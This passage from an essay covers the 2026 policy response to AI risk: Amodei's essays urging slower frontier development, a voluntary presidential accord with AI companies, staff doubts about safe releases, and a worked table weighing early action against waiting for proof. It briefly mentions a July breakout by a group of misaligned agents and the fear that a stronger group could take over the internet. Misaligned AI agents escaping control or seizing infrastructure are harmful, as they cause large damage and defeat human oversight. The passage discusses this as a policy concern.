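In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went beyond the letter and said that companies must slow down how fast they improve their models. Amodei argued that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that the July breakout showed what a group of misaligned agents would do. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier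 company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the evaluator proposal without waiting for anyone else.

Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favorably. Karpf agreed that a commercial race worsens the risks but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially on the advice of the company that was winning. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers were divided.

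On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord is not legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), but the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

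Axios reported on November 24 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back. These employees have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, so their fears are more informative than most. But "many" is imprecise, and the public cannot examine the models.

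Days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. The law would also let the government block risky training, and would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

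Yudkowsky predicted that there would be no fire alarm for AGI, and none of this counts as one, because people still disagree about whether there is a danger. Amodei sees a near miss, while Gebru and Bender see negligence and hype. But Yudkowsky also expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep publicly dismissing such fears until the end, and in 2026 several of them did the opposite. He allowed that the social barrier to voicing these fears might break very shortly before AGI, so 2026 will still fit his prediction if AGI arrives in the next year or two.

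Grace's account fits better so far. A few people spoke first, more than a thousand colleagues joined them, and then chief executives called for measures that they could ignore without consequence a year earlier. The opposing camp she expected has also formed. The practical changes have been modest. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, six companies have made voluntary promises, and the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

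The pace of development has not visibly changed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 less than two weeks after Amodei's September essay and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting progress, so these releases don't contradict him, but they show how little the calls for pacing have restrained anyone. A binding limit, or a company delaying a finished model despite real harm to itself, would be much stronger evidence that the warnings had led to action.

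### Acting early or waiting for proof

Some of this hesitation has a better reason than embarrassment or competition. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for proof that may come too late. This dilemma would trouble even an official who felt no social pressure.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. If it is, it will do 100 units of harm unless a precaution costing 5 units is in place. Waiting a year would show for certain whether the danger is real, but if it is, there is some chance q that the harm comes first. The official who waits pays for the precaution only if it turns out to be needed:

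expected loss from waiting = 0.1 × (100q + 5(1 − q))

| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Act now, with a precaution that works | 5 |
| Act now, with a one-in-five chance that the precaution fails | 7 |
| Wait, if q is 20% | 2.4 |
| Wait, if q is 60% | 6.2 |
| Spend 1 unit on preparing to act quickly, which cuts q from 60% to 20% | 3.4 |

If the precaution is sure to work, waiting is better as long as q is below about 47%. If a precaution designed this early has a one-in-five chance of failing, that threshold rises to 68%. So people who agree that the danger has a 10% chance of being real can still disagree about whether to act now if they differ on how late the proof will come or how well anyone can design rules today.

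Amodei also argues in his essays that an early pause may be less useful than a later one. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behavior from such weak models. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, so he expects an extra year or two would now help a great deal. This is a fair argument about laboratory research, but legislatures and inspectors could have used an earlier pause to prepare, regardless of what the models could do.

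The last row of the table is close to what the July signers requested. They wanted to make a slowdown possible without committing anyone to one, a small precaution worth taking if the tools would shorten the response. But the preparation helps only if someone uses it. If officials accepted the 1-unit loss from preparing and then hesitated as long as before, q would still be 60% and their expected loss would be 7.2, more than if they had waited without preparing.
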